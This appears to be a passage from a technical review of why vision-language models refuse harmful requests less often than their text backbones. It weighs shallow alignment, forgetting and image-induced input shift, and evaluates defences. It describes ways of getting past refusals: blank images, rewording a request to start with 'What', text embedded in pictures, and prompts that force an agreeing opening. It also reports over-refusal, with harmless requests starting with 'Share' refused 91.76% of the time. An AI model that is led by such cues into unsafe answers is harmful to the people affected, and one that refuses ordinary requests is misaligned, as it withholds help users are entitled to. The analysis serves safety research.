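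Tang and colleagues built a similar defence for vision-language models. Every 16 tokens, a classifier checks the hidden state. If it puts the probability of harm above 90%, the system inserts four trained vectors into the answer. The defence leaves the model's weights unchanged. Across three benchmarks, it cut LLaVA's average unsafe rate from 76.05% to 3.22% and Qwen2-VL's from 19.93% to 0.67%.

They interpret the result as reactivating safety awareness that the model already had. That is plausible, but they trained the vectors to produce refusals, so the vectors may have supplied some of that behaviour. Their comparison also suggests that late recognition can be overcome. Trained vectors placed before the answer, with no later intervention, reduced LLaVA's unsafe rate to 3.92%, almost as low as with intervention during the answer. The later intervention made a large difference only for images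 that the researchers had optimised to cause harmful output, where the unsafe rate was 3.59% with it and 61.79% without it. With ordinary harmful pictures, LLaVA can apparently refuse from the first word if something prompts it to.

### Refusals tied to words in the question

A vision-language model can also learn to refuse for the wrong reason. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) examined VLGuard, a dataset developers use to teach refusals after vision-language training. More than 80% of its harmless questions began with "What", while only harmful ones began with "Share". A model could therefore do well on the training data by relying on the first word.

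Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on a mix of VLGuard and ordinary data cut its unsafe rate on VLGuard's test requests from 64.25% to 0.23%. The researchers then reworded those requests to begin with "What". The unsafe rate rose to 24.66% with one rewording per request, and to 54.98% with three, when a request counted as a failure if any of its rewordings drew an unsafe answer. Rewording without "What" had little effect, so the extra attempts alone cannot explain the increase.

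The effect was even larger on harmless requests, where starting with "Share" raised the refusal rate from 4.48% to 91.76%. In a separate check, masking the word "What" raised the probability of a refusal, while masking "Share" lowered it.

The model had learned more than the word. With a single "What" rewording, the trained model still refused 70.14% of the harmful requests. LLaVA without the safety training gave unsafe answers to 74.43% of them, about three times the trained model's rate. "Mirage" is therefore a fair description of the 0.23%, but too strong for the protection as a whole.

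The same team tried unlearning, which trains the model away from harmful answers without showing it refusals to copy. With the better of two methods, the unsafe rate was 10.18% with three "What" rewordings, and the model refused only 7.56% of the harmless "Share" requests. In the ICLR 2026 version of *Safety Mirage*, unlearning's largest advantage over ordinary safety training is about 60 percentage points. But unlearning did not restore refusals. Before any rewording, 93.96% of the model's responses to harmful requests were irrelevant.

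All of this training came after LLaVA had learned to use images, so the experiment cannot show that the backbone's original safety training was superficial. It is more useful as a warning about attempts to restore safety with further training. A model that stops answering harmful requests after a small amount of safety training may have recovered its old behaviour, or it may have learned to refuse in response to a cue in the new examples.

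Words other than those that begin a question can also act as such cues. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash harmless requests on sensitive subjects with a neutral instruction to respond to the text, and it refused 24% of them. When the instruction also mentioned "any file attached", the model refused 40%, although there was no file.

### Why would a picture disturb the opening?

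In Liu and colleagues' test of LLaVA, adding a blank image cut the odds of a safe response from about 51 to 1 to about 0.76 to 1, a factor of nearly 70. Shallow alignment explains why the damage is so large, because a shallowly aligned model has little else to keep it safe once the opening of its response is disturbed. It does not explain why a blank image disturbs the opening.

Not all irrelevant input has this kind of effect, either. *The Uncontrolled Variable* padded harmless but sensitive requests to Qwen3-VL-8B with filler text that took up as many tokens as a blank image. The model refused 54% of the requests without padding and no more than 54% with it, while the largest blank image raised refusals to 86%. For this model, the image's effect was therefore not due only to the amount of input it added.

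Shallow alignment also doesn't explain the direction of that change. It predicts only that a model's opening words will be easy to change. Blank images made this model and three commercial ones more cautious, but made two other open models less safe. If pictures only disrupted fragile refusals, they should not also create new ones.

A defender of the shallow-alignment explanation could use the mechanism from *Safety Mirage*. Vision-language training data contains almost no refusals, so a model could learn to start a helpful answer whenever it sees a picture, just as models trained on VLGuard learned to do with the word "What". Later training to refuse harmful image requests could teach the opposite association, which would fit the commercial models' extra caution. None of these experiments tests this idea directly. If it is right, the association would come from training with images, though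 the backbone's shallow alignment would still make it more damaging. A text-only test could miss it, because the model might refuse typed requests as reliably as before.

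## Forgetting: does vision-language training erase the model's refusals?

Catastrophic forgetting happens when training a neural network on something new makes it much worse at something it had already learned. Palit and colleagues trace the idea to Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen's work in 1989, and researchers have since found it in image classifiers, systems that learn by trial and error, and language models. To test whether a vision-language model has forgotten its refusals, researchers can check whether it answers more harmful text requests than its backbone did.

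### How new training overwrites old behaviour

A neural network does not keep each ability in its own set of weights. Most weights contribute to many abilities, so a change that improves one can damage another. Each training step moves the weights by −η∇L_new, where L_new is the error on the new data, ∇L_new is its gradient (the direction in which that error rises fastest) and η is a small step size. The effect on the error for an old task is approximately

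change in L_old ≈ −η (∇L_old · ∇L_new).

When the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and a step that helps the new task also helps the old one. When they are at right angles, the step leaves the old task unchanged, and when they point in opposite directions, it harms the old task. In a network with two weights, for example, the gradients might be (2, 1) for the new task and (−1, 0.5) for the old one. Their dot product is −2 + 0.5 = −1.5, so a step with η = 0.1 raises the old task's error by about 0.15.

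Vision-language training includes almost no harmful requests, so its error hardly changes if the model stops refusing them, and nothing in the training corrects the loss. If developers trained the model on refusals at the same time, they would correct those errors too.

Zheng and colleagues observed this kind of conflict in their experiment with facts about invented people. During the first 150 steps of training on new people, the gradients for the old and new questions pointed in opposite directions. Those steps also changed the weights in nearly the same space as the earlier question-and-answer training had, which suggests they were undoing that training. Later steps changed the weights in largely different directions.

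### The same text before and after training

Zong and colleagues gave the same text-only prompts to backbones and finished models. Their tests included AdvBench, a set of about 500 blunt harmful instructions, and XSTest, which has 200 unsafe questions and 250 harmless ones that only sound unsafe. The table shows how often Vicuna-7B and several versions of LLaVA-1.5 built on it answered, as judged by keyword matching. "Cleaned" models were trained again after the researchers removed harmful examples they had found in the training data.

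| Model | AdvBench answered (%) | XSTest unsafe answered (%) | XSTest harmless answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B (backbone) | 3.28 | 9.5 | 74.0 |
| LLaVA, full training | 6.45 | 26.5 | 91.2 |
| LLaVA, LoRA | 10.62 | 31.0 | 88.0 |
| LLaVA, full training, cleaned | 5.77 | 22.5 | 83.1 |
| LLaVA, LoRA, cleaned | 5.96 | 21.5 | 88.0 |

Every version of LLaVA refuses fewer harmful requests than its backbone. The drop is smaller for the 13-billion-parameter models, where the share of harmful requests answered rises from 0.38% to 2.12% on AdvBench and from 5.5% to 10.0% on XSTest. The largest rise on AdvBench was in MiniGPT-v2, whose developers applied LoRA to Llama-2-Chat. Llama-2-Chat answered none of the harmful instructions and MiniGPT-v2 answered 19.04%, so a very safe backbone is no guarantee against forgetting.

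Surprisingly, LoRA did more damage than full training, even though it changes far fewer parameters. Zong and colleagues suspected the 247 LLaVA training examples that Llama-Guard had flagged as unsafe, reasoning that LoRA learns more readily from a small number of examples. The two methods did about equally well once those examples were removed, which supports this explanation.

Cleaning the training data reversed about a quarter of the 17-point rise on XSTest under full training and 44% of the 21.5-point rise under LoRA. Harmless data probably caused much of the remaining rise, although Llama-Guard may have missed some harmful examples.

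These results also depend on the choice of judge. Llama-Guard rated 11% of the smaller model's answers to XSTest's unsafe questions as unsafe, up from 1.5%, but the larger model's rate stayed at 1%. The larger model's extra answers may have been mostly harmless. But Llama-Guard also makes mistakes, such as passing a fake product review that LLaVA-13B had written on request.

Zong and colleagues also tested requests that include an instruction to open the answer with agreement. Vicuna-7B answered 69.42% of these requests before vision-language training and 78.27% after it. For the larger model, the figure rose from 49.81% to 74.23%. Both backbones were therefore shallowly aligned before vision-language training, and the training made them refuse even less often.

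### A change in willingness or in judgement?

LLaVA also answered more of the harmless XSTest questions than Vicuna did. It may still recognise harm as well as before and simply be more willing to answer everything. Signal detection theory has a measure that separates these two possibilities:

d′ = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused),

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. A model that refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often has a d′ of zero, however many it refuses.

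Vicuna-7B refused 90.5% of the unsafe questions and 26.0% of the harmless ones, so its d′ is 1.31 + 0.64 = 1.95. LLaVA-7B refused 73.5% and 8.8% of the same sets, which gives 0.63 + 1.35 = 1.98. For the 13-billion-parameter pair, d′ is 2.28 before vision-language training and 2.33 after. MiniGPT-v2 has a lower d′ than Llama-2-Chat, 2.19 compared with 2.36, but with so few questions the difference could be chance.

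On this test, vision-language training seems to have left the models' ability to tell harmful questions from harmless ones almost intact, but changed how suspicious a question had to look before they refused it. The calculation is only a rough guide, because it assumes that both kinds of question follow bell curves of the same shape and it relies on keyword matching. Even so, it gives reason to doubt that the training erased what the backbone had learned about harm.

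The evidence from Lee and colleagues is mixed. After vision-language training, Llama-2-Chat's refusals of harmless XSTest questions dropped from 68.0% to 19.6%, which again suggests it had become more willing to answer. But Vicuna-7B's refusals fell only from 27.3% to 25.3%, while its rate of unsafe responses to harmful text rose from 11.6% to 58.7%. That looks more like a reduced ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The 25.3% figure is also hard to reconcile with Zong and colleagues' results, where essentially the same finished model refused only 8.8% of the harmless questions.

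### Blank pictures as a stand-in for no picture

*Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues, 2024) compared three vision-language models with related language models. The researchers took 40 questions on eight forbidden subjects from an existing dataset, along with four prompts meant to get past refusals. They added each prompt to each question, which made 160 altered versions and 200 questions in all. Each language model answered every question once. Each vision-language model answered every question twice, once with a related picture and once with a blank white one. The researchers labelled all 1,800 answers themselves as refusals, neutral, harmful or not applicable. On a sample of 100 answers, their agreement was moderate (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.674, where 1 is perfect).

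All three vision-language models gave harmful answers more often than the language models did. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the difference from Vicuna-13B was 6 percentage points on the plain questions and 27.5 points on the altered ones. On 40 questions, six points is only two or three answers, so the result on the altered questions is much stronger evidence.

Pantazopoulos and colleagues favour forgetting, but they never tested the vision-language models without an image. They used the blank picture to imitate text-only input, which it does poorly. In *VLM-Guard* (2025), LLaVA-1.5-7B had an unsafe rate of 15% on text alone and 34% on the same requests with a blank image. Some or all of LLaVA's increase could therefore be due to input shift. Forgetting also can't explain why, on the altered questions, the models gave more harmful answers with a blank picture than with a related one, since the weights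 were the same in both cases.

### When safety falls and general ability holds

Lee and colleagues tried to rule out harmful training data as the cause. They used one classifier to remove unsafe text from LLaVA's training data and another to remove unsafe images. After they trained Llama-2-Chat on the filtered data, its unsafe rate on text still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%.

Those averages combine two different tests. On SorryBench, which contains mostly direct harmful requests, the unsafe rate rose from 6.5% to 26.2%. On WildJailbreak, whose requests often disguise their purpose, it rose from 10.9% to 58.1%. These figures produce the reported averages only if WildJailbreak supplied almost nine-tenths of the requests, so the 54.4% mainly reflects disguised requests, and about a quarter is a better estimate of the unsafe rate for direct ones.

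The researchers tested the model every 400 training steps, and its unsafe rate on text rose as training went on. At the same points, they compared its hidden states for harmful questions with those of the original Llama-2-Chat. They used cosine similarity,

cos(h_old, h_new) = (h_old · h_new) / (|h_old| |h_new|),

which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was close to 1 in the earliest layers. In layers 6 to 14, the "safety layers" linked to refusals, it fell to about 0.5, the equivalent of a 60-degree turn. It fell gradually over the course of training, although it was already fairly low at the first measurements.

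By itself, this is weak evidence that training damaged the safety layers. The similarity was even lower in the deepest layers, at about 0.2. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so small differences build up. A low similarity in layer 14 may therefore be due to changed weights in layer 3. The comparison also covered only harmful questions, and the hidden states for harmless ones may have changed just as much. The better evidence is that freezing layers 6 to 14 preserved some text refusals, while freezing earlier or later layers did not.

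The common shift that Palit and colleagues describe would also lower the similarity while preserving the differences between hidden states. A cosine similarity of 0.5 could therefore mean that the model no longer separates harmful from harmless requests, or that it still separates them but in a different region of the hidden-state space.

General ability did not fall along with safety. Llama-2-Chat averaged 51.4% on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and languages both before and after vision-language training. Its trivia score rose from 55.7% to 58.6%, and its maths score fell from 17.8% to 16.3%. It is unclear whether such a selective loss should be called forgetting.

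The gradient account predicts that a network will forget a skill only where new training conflicts with the old and gives the network no practice at that skill, whereas catastrophic forgetting is usually pictured as a decline in nearly everything the network used to do. Questions about pictures give a model plenty of practice at recalling facts, reasoning and following instructions, but almost none at refusing, and every sample answer rewards it for helping. Training on such data should therefore damage only its refusals.

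The loss may not always be limited to refusals. Zong and colleagues found that scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 48.55% for Vicuna-7B to 36.52% for LLaVA-7B, and by about 10 points for the larger pair of models. Scores on a test of everyday instructions barely changed. LLaVA had evidently lost some other ability too, though this could be skill at MMLU's question format more than knowledge.

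One could also describe the change as learning a new habit of always answering. This fits LLaVA's results on XSTest well, and a few counterexamples might be enough to break the habit.

### Models that kept their text safety

The main evidence against forgetting comes from Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*. They collected 20,531 images of pornography, blood, insulting gestures, alcohol, cigarettes, guns and knives, and had a model write a caption for each. They then gave the captions to three vision-language models and three language models, with an instruction to describe the harmful content. Llama-2-7B judged whether each response was toxic, and each model's score was the share of its responses that were not.

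Averaged over the seven subjects, each vision-language model scored slightly lower than the language model it was built on. LLaVA-1.6 scored 33.0%, compared with 33.8% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. InstructBLIP scored 22.8%, compared with 23.5% for Vicuna-7B, and Qwen-VL-Chat scored 74.6%, compared with 75.9% for Qwen-7B-Chat. The largest difference on any one subject was under three points. Xu and colleagues conclude that vision-language training preserved the language models' safety on text.

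Two of the three pairs are poor tests of that conclusion. InstructBLIP's language model was frozen during vision-language training, so the training could not have made it forget anything. Zong and colleagues list the backbone of Qwen-VL-Chat as Qwen-7B, the version without chat training. If that is right, Qwen-VL-Chat was not built from Qwen-7B-Chat, and comparing the two does not show what vision-language training changed. The Qwen pair that Pantazopoulos and colleagues used has the same problem.

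LLaVA-1.6 and Mistral are the only clear case, and their text safety score hardly changed. The table shows this result alongside the others, with Xu and colleagues' scores converted to unsafe rates.

| Backbone → finished model | Text test | Unsafe before (%) | Unsafe after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B → LLaVA-1.5 | AdvBench | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Vicuna-7B → LLaVA-1.5 | XSTest | 9.5 | 26.5 |
| Vicuna-7B → LLaVA-1.5 | SorryBench and WildJailbreak | 11.6 | 58.7 |
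| Llama-2-Chat → MiniGPT-v2 | AdvBench | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Llama-2-Chat → model trained like LLaVA | SorryBench and WildJailbreak | 10.4 | 54.4 |
| Mistral-7B → LLaVA-1.6 | Captions of harmful images | 66.2 | 67.0 |

The size of the rise depends heavily on the test. Between Vicuna-7B and LLaVA-1.5, it is 3 points on AdvBench and 47 points on Lee and colleagues' tests. AdvBench's requests are so blatant that a model's safety training can weaken considerably and the model will still refuse nearly all of them. Disguised requests are closer to the borderline between refusing and answering, so the same weakening leads the model to answer more of them.

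Greater willingness to answer probably can't account for all 47 points. LLaVA-7B's threshold for refusing moved by about 0.7 standard deviations on XSTest. A shift of that size would raise an unsafe rate of 11.6% to about 31%, well short of the observed 58.7%. Differences between the judges don't explain the gap, because Lee and colleagues counted only harmful responses, which is normally stricter than counting every response that isn't a refusal. The model may also have lost some of its ability to recognise harm in disguised requests.

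The backbone also matters. Mistral-7B-Instruct gave toxic responses to two-thirds of the captions before any vision-language training, so it had less safety to lose than Llama-2-Chat. That can't be the full explanation, since Mistral's safety score could still have fallen from 34% to zero.

The task and the judge may explain the rest. Xu and colleagues asked for descriptions of things like cigarettes and knives, which is very different from asking for help with a crime. A judge that scores a caption by its subject would also give similar scores to any two models that described that subject, however differently they treated dangerous requests. The result is good evidence that vision-language training does not always damage behaviour on text, but it provides little evidence about the kinds of request on which the other studies found a loss.

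### Do newer models forget?

Most of these backbones date from 2023. Evidence from newer models is more encouraging but less direct. Li and colleagues tested six models whose developers had added image input to an existing language model, including versions of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. Without an image, these models refused between 85.6% and 97.8% of harmful text requests. Four other models, which their developers describe as multimodal from the start, refused between 79.2% and 99.6%.

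These models can still refuse text requests. But the study used requests that models reliably refuse, so it would miss a loss on borderline or disguised ones. Li and colleagues also did not test the backbones, so although Qwen2.5-VL-7B refuses 90.7% of the requests, its backbone could have refused 91% or 99%.

Even a direct comparison would be harder to interpret now than in 2023. If developers give a model more safety training after it has learned to use images, its final score reflects both any forgetting and the later repair. To separate the two, researchers would need copies of the model from before and after each stage. Models trained on text and images together from the beginning have no earlier text-only backbone to compare against.

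### Forgetting that reverses itself

Zheng and colleagues easily restored Llama-2-Chat's refusals, which suggests that some apparent forgetting is a loss of access to abilities the model still has. They also trained a newer Llama model on a series of different tasks, and its accuracy on an earlier task sometimes dropped to zero and then rebounded as it trained on later ones. If training had erased the ability, practice on other tasks should not have brought it back.

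Palit and colleagues produced this effect under controlled conditions. They taught a model two groups of facts, A and B, and then trained it on new facts whose answers resembled those in B. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered even though the model never saw those facts again, and then declined slowly without recovering again. When the new answers were a mixture that resembled both groups, recall declined slowly without collapsing first.

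The common shift in hidden states causes the collapse, and normalisation explains the recovery. The model rescales its hidden states to a fixed length, so a large common shift shrinks the part that distinguishes one fact from another. This helps at first, while the model's individual guesses about the new facts are wrong. Once the model has learned those facts, the shift hinders it, and training reverses the shift but not the slower changes to individual facts.

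Vision-language training resembles the case that produces a collapse because its answers are almost uniformly helpful, but it is unclear whether a recovery would follow. In Palit and colleagues' model, the common shift shrinks because it interferes with telling the new facts apart, whereas a general readiness to help does not interfere with anything in vision-language data. Lee and colleagues report that unsafe answers rose over the course of training and did not later recede, which fits either a shift that never shrinks or gradual erosion. Their measurements were 400 steps apart, so they could have missed a brief collapse like the one Zheng and colleagues saw within 150 steps.

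Palit and colleagues also offer a way around the main weakness of repair experiments, that a model might relearn refusals from the new examples. They removed a single direction from each weight update in a pretrained language model, and its recall of old facts returned without any retraining. If the same operation restored text refusals in a vision-language model, those refusals must have survived vision-language training. If it failed, they might still have survived in some other form, since refusing a request is different from recalling a fact.

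### Damage that text tests miss

Text-only tests detect only part of the safety loss. LLaVA-7B answered 6.45% of AdvBench's requests in text, but 87.46% of VLGuard's harmful requests about harmless pictures. The requests differ, so the two rates don't give an exact safety gap, but the difference is large enough that text forgetting leaves much of it unexplained. Input shift is one possible explanation. Another is that training changed the weights in a way that affects behaviour only when there is a picture.

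Gulati and Raval (2026) showed in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* that further training can erode a vision-language model's safety alignment. They started with Gemma3-4B, a finished model that already accepted images, and used LoRA to train it on photographs of faces paired with racist answers. They then tested it on 150 ordinary text prompts and 250 ordinary questions about pictures, all unrelated to the training data. The model answered each one three times, and a judge model scored every answer from 0 (harmless) to 100 (severely harmful). Only the worst of the three answers counted.

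The average score was 70.71 on the picture questions and 41.19 on the text prompts. These scores measure severity, not the percentage of harmful answers. The difference was even clearer when the researchers used much smaller LoRA matrices, which limit how much training can change the model. The picture score was then 39.12, but the text score was only 1.19, about the same as before training, so a text-only test would have found almost nothing wrong with the model.

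This is limited support for the idea that a model can learn to behave differently whenever it sees a picture. The text prompts and the picture questions were different, which may explain some of the gap. Gulati and Raval also report the same score, 39.12, with the same margin of error, for a separate experiment in which only 10% of the training data was harmful. The match could be a coincidence, but it may be a copying error in one of the two results.

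Ordinary vision-language training is also far milder than training on racist answers. Further training on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated subject partly reversed the harm from the racist data. It lowered the picture score from 70.71 to 40.79, still far above the original 1.37.

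## Input shift: do images fall outside what refusal training covered?

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes mismatched generalization, a gap between what a model can do and what its safety training covers. The input-shift explanation applies this idea to images, which a model learns to use only after its safety training.

### One request in five forms

In the most direct test, Liu and colleagues gave each model VLSafe's 1,110 harmful written requests in five forms: with the original photograph, with a blank image instead, with the photograph plus random noise, with a written caption instead of the photograph, and alone. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged the responses. The table shows the share judged unsafe for two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and for ShareGPT4V, which has the same design as LLaVA but different training data.

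| Model | Photograph (%) | Blank image (%) | Noisy photograph (%) | Caption (%) | Request alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.53 | 56.87 | 57.21 | 5.52 | 1.91 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.80 | 38.51 | 32.88 | 1.25 | 0.68 |
| ShareGPT4V | 57.09 | 52.36 | 55.29 | 5.32 | 4.13 |

The caption is a useful control because it describes the scene in words. It raised the smaller LLaVA's unsafe rate by less than 4 points, while the photograph raised it by almost 60. The image format therefore matters much more than the scene shown. The control is imperfect because LLaVA turns each picture into 576 vectors, and a caption is usually much shorter. Liu and colleagues did not test filler text of the same length, which would have shown whether the amount of input matters.

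Blank images are also unusual, since vision-language training mostly uses pictures of things. That may be why the blank image weakened the larger LLaVA's safety more than the photograph did. But this unusualness can't be the main reason for the loss of safety, because ordinary photographs weakened it more than blank images did in the other two models.

Other teams have confirmed that a blank image raises LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate, but they found smaller increases than the 55 points in Liu and colleagues' test. The rise was 39 points in *The Uncontrolled Variable* by Zhang and colleagues, 28 on HADES in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* by Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), and 19 in *VLM-Guard*. These studies used different requests and judges, so the 55-point figure is best read as the top of a range.

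Some newer models show no such effect. Zhang and colleagues found that a blank image changed the unsafe rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 4% to 7% and that of InternVL3-8B from 5% to 2%, and neither change was statistically significant.

### How much forgetting could the test hide?

Liu and colleagues ran their text-only tests on the finished vision-language model, after training had changed its weights, although they describe the results as those of the backbone. They did not test the original Vicuna, so their experiment cannot measure forgetting.

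LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate on VLSafe text was 1.91%, so forgetting can have added at most 1.91 points to that rate. Ordinary forgetting, which also affects text, is therefore a poor explanation for the 60-point safety gap on these requests.

The limit on how much forgetting could explain is much higher on the second test set, 330 requests that people had written to get past refusals. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 12.73% of them unsafely with text alone and 21.52% with a photograph. Forgetting could account for up to 12.73 points, more than the 8.79 points the photograph added.

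Apart from these two limits, vision-language training may have taught LLaVA to answer whenever the input includes a picture. To rule this out, researchers would have to test the same pictures on a backbone that this training had not changed.

### Moving the hidden state back

Liu and colleagues also compared the last token's hidden states at the model's final layer across the five forms. The three forms with an image fell in one region and the two text forms in another. This is weak evidence by itself, because any model that treats images and text differently will represent them differently.

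They therefore tried to undo the shift while the model was running by adding the opposite of their estimate, α[h(x) − h(x, blank)], to the hidden state. A strength α of 1 worked well. One version calculated the bracketed term separately for each request. The other used a single direction for the whole dataset, the one along which the differences between text and blank-image states varied most. On VLSafe, the first version cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate from 61.53% to 3.15%, and the second cut it to 5.41%. Both lowered accuracy on science questions by about two points.

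The 3.15% is less impressive than it looks. If the picture in the request is itself the blank image and α is 1, the correction gives

h(x, blank) + h(x) − h(x, blank) = h(x).

If the image is blank, the model continues from the hidden state it would have had with text alone. With a photograph, the corrected state is the text-only state plus whatever distinguishes the photograph from a blank image. The result shows that the text-only state still leads to refusal in the finished model, but it does not show which part of the shift had prevented the refusal.

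A single direction is a better test because it contains nothing specific to the request. When Liu and colleagues estimated the direction from VLSafe alone, it also cut the unsafe rate on the 330 disguised requests from 21.52% to 6.06%. But the rate on those requests was 12.73% without any image. If the correction only removed an unwanted shift, it should not have made the model safer than it was on plain text, so it probably also made the model more cautious in general. Tests with science questions and everyday photographs would not reveal whether the model refused more harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

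The correction also worked less well when Yang and colleagues tried it on a LoRA version of LLaVA-1.5-7B. On HADES requests with real photographs, it lowered the unsafe rate from 68.3% to 53.1%, while the original Vicuna's rate on text was 26.1%. On FigStep, where the harmful instruction is in the picture, the rate rose from 59.0% to 62.8%. The model version, the requests and the judge all differed from Liu and colleagues' test, so it is unclear which of them explains the weaker result.

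### Harmful pictures and their captions

Xu and colleagues tested pictures that were themselves harmful. When they replaced captions of these pictures with the originals, the share of responses free of toxic content fell from 33.0% to 0.9% for LLaVA-1.6, from 22.8% to 0.4% for InstructBLIP and from 74.6% to 4.6% for Qwen-VL-Chat.

InstructBLIP is the most informative of the three because its language model stayed frozen during vision-language training. The same language model weights produced both results, so forgetting cannot explain the difference between them.

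Misreading the pictures is a possible but weak explanation. A model that mistook a gun for a tool would probably give a harmless description, which the judge would count as a success. The near-total failure suggests that the models recognised enough to describe what they were asked about. But captions also state the harm more explicitly than pictures do.

### The layers where refusal starts

To find out where pictures and captions diverge, Xu and colleagues first located the layers at which a refusal takes shape. A language model normally uses its output matrix only once, to turn the final hidden state into probabilities for the next token. They applied that matrix to the hidden state at every layer j, which gives a provisional probability P_j(v) for each token v, and measured how much it changed from the layer before:

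D_j(v) = log[P_j(v) / P_{j−1}(v)].

The method places the start of refusal at the first layer where the log probability of an apologetic word such as "sorry" increases more than that of any other token. Suppose the probability of "sorry" rises from 0.1% to 2% between two layers, while that of "The" rises from 20% to 30%. The increases in natural log probability are about 3.0 and 0.4, so the method selects "sorry", even though "The" is still fifteen times as likely.

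As a check, Xu and colleagues stopped the model from attending to the harmful words in a caption, five layers at a time. Refusals fell most when they did this in the layers that the method had identified, which supports the method's choice of layers. However, they had instructed the models to reply "Sorry but I cannot" to harmful input, so the method may have found the layers that carry out this instruction instead of those where the original safety training acts.

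They then averaged the hidden states of each picture and, separately, of its caption, and calculated the cosine similarity between the two averages. In the layers where refusal starts, it was well below CLIP's similarity for the same pairs. CLIP is a poor baseline, because its developers trained it to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors, and a cosine of 0.3 in one model need not mean the same as 0.3 in another. The low similarity is compatible with input shift, but it does not show that the mismatch causes the failure.

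Changing the hidden states gives stronger evidence. When Xu and colleagues added a caption's average hidden state to each of the picture's hidden states, the models defended better against harmful pictures, especially when the change was made in the layers where refusal starts. Like Liu and colleagues' correction for individual requests, this method gives the model a text version of the harm. The improvement shows that those layers can still produce a refusal when a picture is present.

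Their training experiment avoids that problem to some extent. They built a model on Mistral-7B and added a training objective that favored giving each picture hidden states close to those of its caption. They did not train it to refuse harmful pictures. On average, 21.2% of its responses to the harmful pictures were free of toxic content, compared with 0.9% for LLaVA-1.6, which also uses Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B alone had scored 33.8% when given captions. The new model performed about as well as similar models on ordinary vision tasks.

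This is some of the best evidence for input shift, because the model's refusals extended to pictures without new examples of refusing them. The evidence isn't entirely clean, because the method also gives the model a related text with each picture, from a collection that includes about 5,000 harmful texts. The model still did better than LLaVA-1.5 when Xu and colleagues left out the related text, so the extra text at test time explains only part of the gain.

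### Measuring the modality gap

If models lose safety training because image vectors lie far from text vectors, models with a wider gap between the two should be less safe. Yang and colleagues tested this with the modality integration rate (MIR). *Deciphering Cross-Modal Alignment in Large Vision-Language Models with Modality Integration Rate* (2024) proposed MIR as a measure of how well a model has learned to combine images and text. Despite the name, a higher rate means a wider gap.

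MIR compares the whole cloud of image vectors with the whole cloud of text vectors at every layer k:

MIR = log Σ_k FID(image vectors at layer k, text vectors at layer k).

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, is

|μ_image − μ_text|² + Tr[Σ_image + Σ_text − 2(Σ_image Σ_text)^½],

where μ is the centre of a cloud, Σ is its covariance matrix, which describes its spread and shape, and Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If each vector were a single number, this would reduce to the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. Means of 3 and 1 and standard deviations of 2 and 1 would give 4 + 1 = 5. Before comparing the clouds, MIR removes outliers and rescales the vectors so that text vectors have an average length of 1 at each layer.

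Across their models, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between the unsafe rate on HADES and the gap in the finished model. The correlation was 0.78 when they measured the gap after the first stage of vision-language training. The gaps after the first and second stages correlated at 0.93.

The second result is the most useful for distinguishing the explanations because the backbone stays frozen in the first stage. Changes to its weights therefore cannot have caused a gap that already exists when that stage ends. But Yang and colleagues measured safety only after the second stage, when the backbone had changed too, so forgetting may have contributed to the unsafe rates they report.

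They describe the gap as emerging in the first stage, but it is more accurate to say that this stage fails to close it, since nothing makes an untrained projector produce vectors that resemble those of words. The training objective rewards any vectors that lead the backbone to the right caption, even if they are far from text vectors. In LLaVA-7B after this stage, image vectors were more than 30 times as far from text vectors as text vectors were from each other.

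### Too few models for a correlation

The appendix to Yang and colleagues' paper lists the gap for only six models.

| Model | MIR after first stage | MIR after second stage |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-13B, full training | 2.69 | 2.71 |
| LLaVA-13B, LoRA | 2.69 | 2.80 |
| LLaVA-7B, full training | 3.35 | 3.09 |
| LLaVA-7B, LoRA | 3.35 | 3.81 |
| ShareGPT4V | 2.48 | 2.53 |
| Yang and colleagues' own model | 2.27 | 1.85 |

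With six independent models, the 95% confidence interval would be about −0.24 to 0.97 for a correlation of 0.71 and about −0.09 to 0.97 for a correlation of 0.78, so both would include zero.

These models are not independent, either. Four are versions of LLaVA-1.5, and the two of each size share a first stage, so the table has only four different values for that stage. The 13-billion-parameter models have narrower gaps than their 7-billion-parameter counterparts, but larger models may be safer for other reasons. Yang and colleagues trained the last model specifically to have a narrow gap. The correlations justify an experiment but are too weak to support a general rule about vision-language models.

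### Training with a narrower gap

Yang and colleagues did run one. They trained new projectors with a penalty on the distance between image and text vectors. For m image vectors f_a and n text vectors t_b from the same picture and caption, the penalty is

L_distance = (1/mn) Σ_a Σ_b |f_a − t_b|²,

and the projector minimises L_caption + αL_distance. Early in training, they set α so that the two terms were about the same size, because otherwise the penalty would have swamped the caption loss.

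For each image vector, the average squared distance to the caption's vectors equals the squared distance to their mean, plus a constant. The penalty therefore pulls every patch vector towards the same point. On its own, it would make all the patch vectors identical and leave the model with no information about the picture. The caption loss keeps them different, because the backbone can't predict the right words unless the vectors distinguish a dog from a car.

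In the LoRA version of LLaVA-7B, the penalty cut the unsafe rate on HADES requests with real photographs from 68.3% to 52.0%. The original Vicuna's rate on text was 26.1%, so the penalty closed about 39% of the gap. Some of that gap may come from forgetting, which a penalty on the projector probably would not repair, so the penalty may have removed a larger share of the image effect. The average score on ten ordinary vision tests fell slightly, from 49.6 to 48.5.

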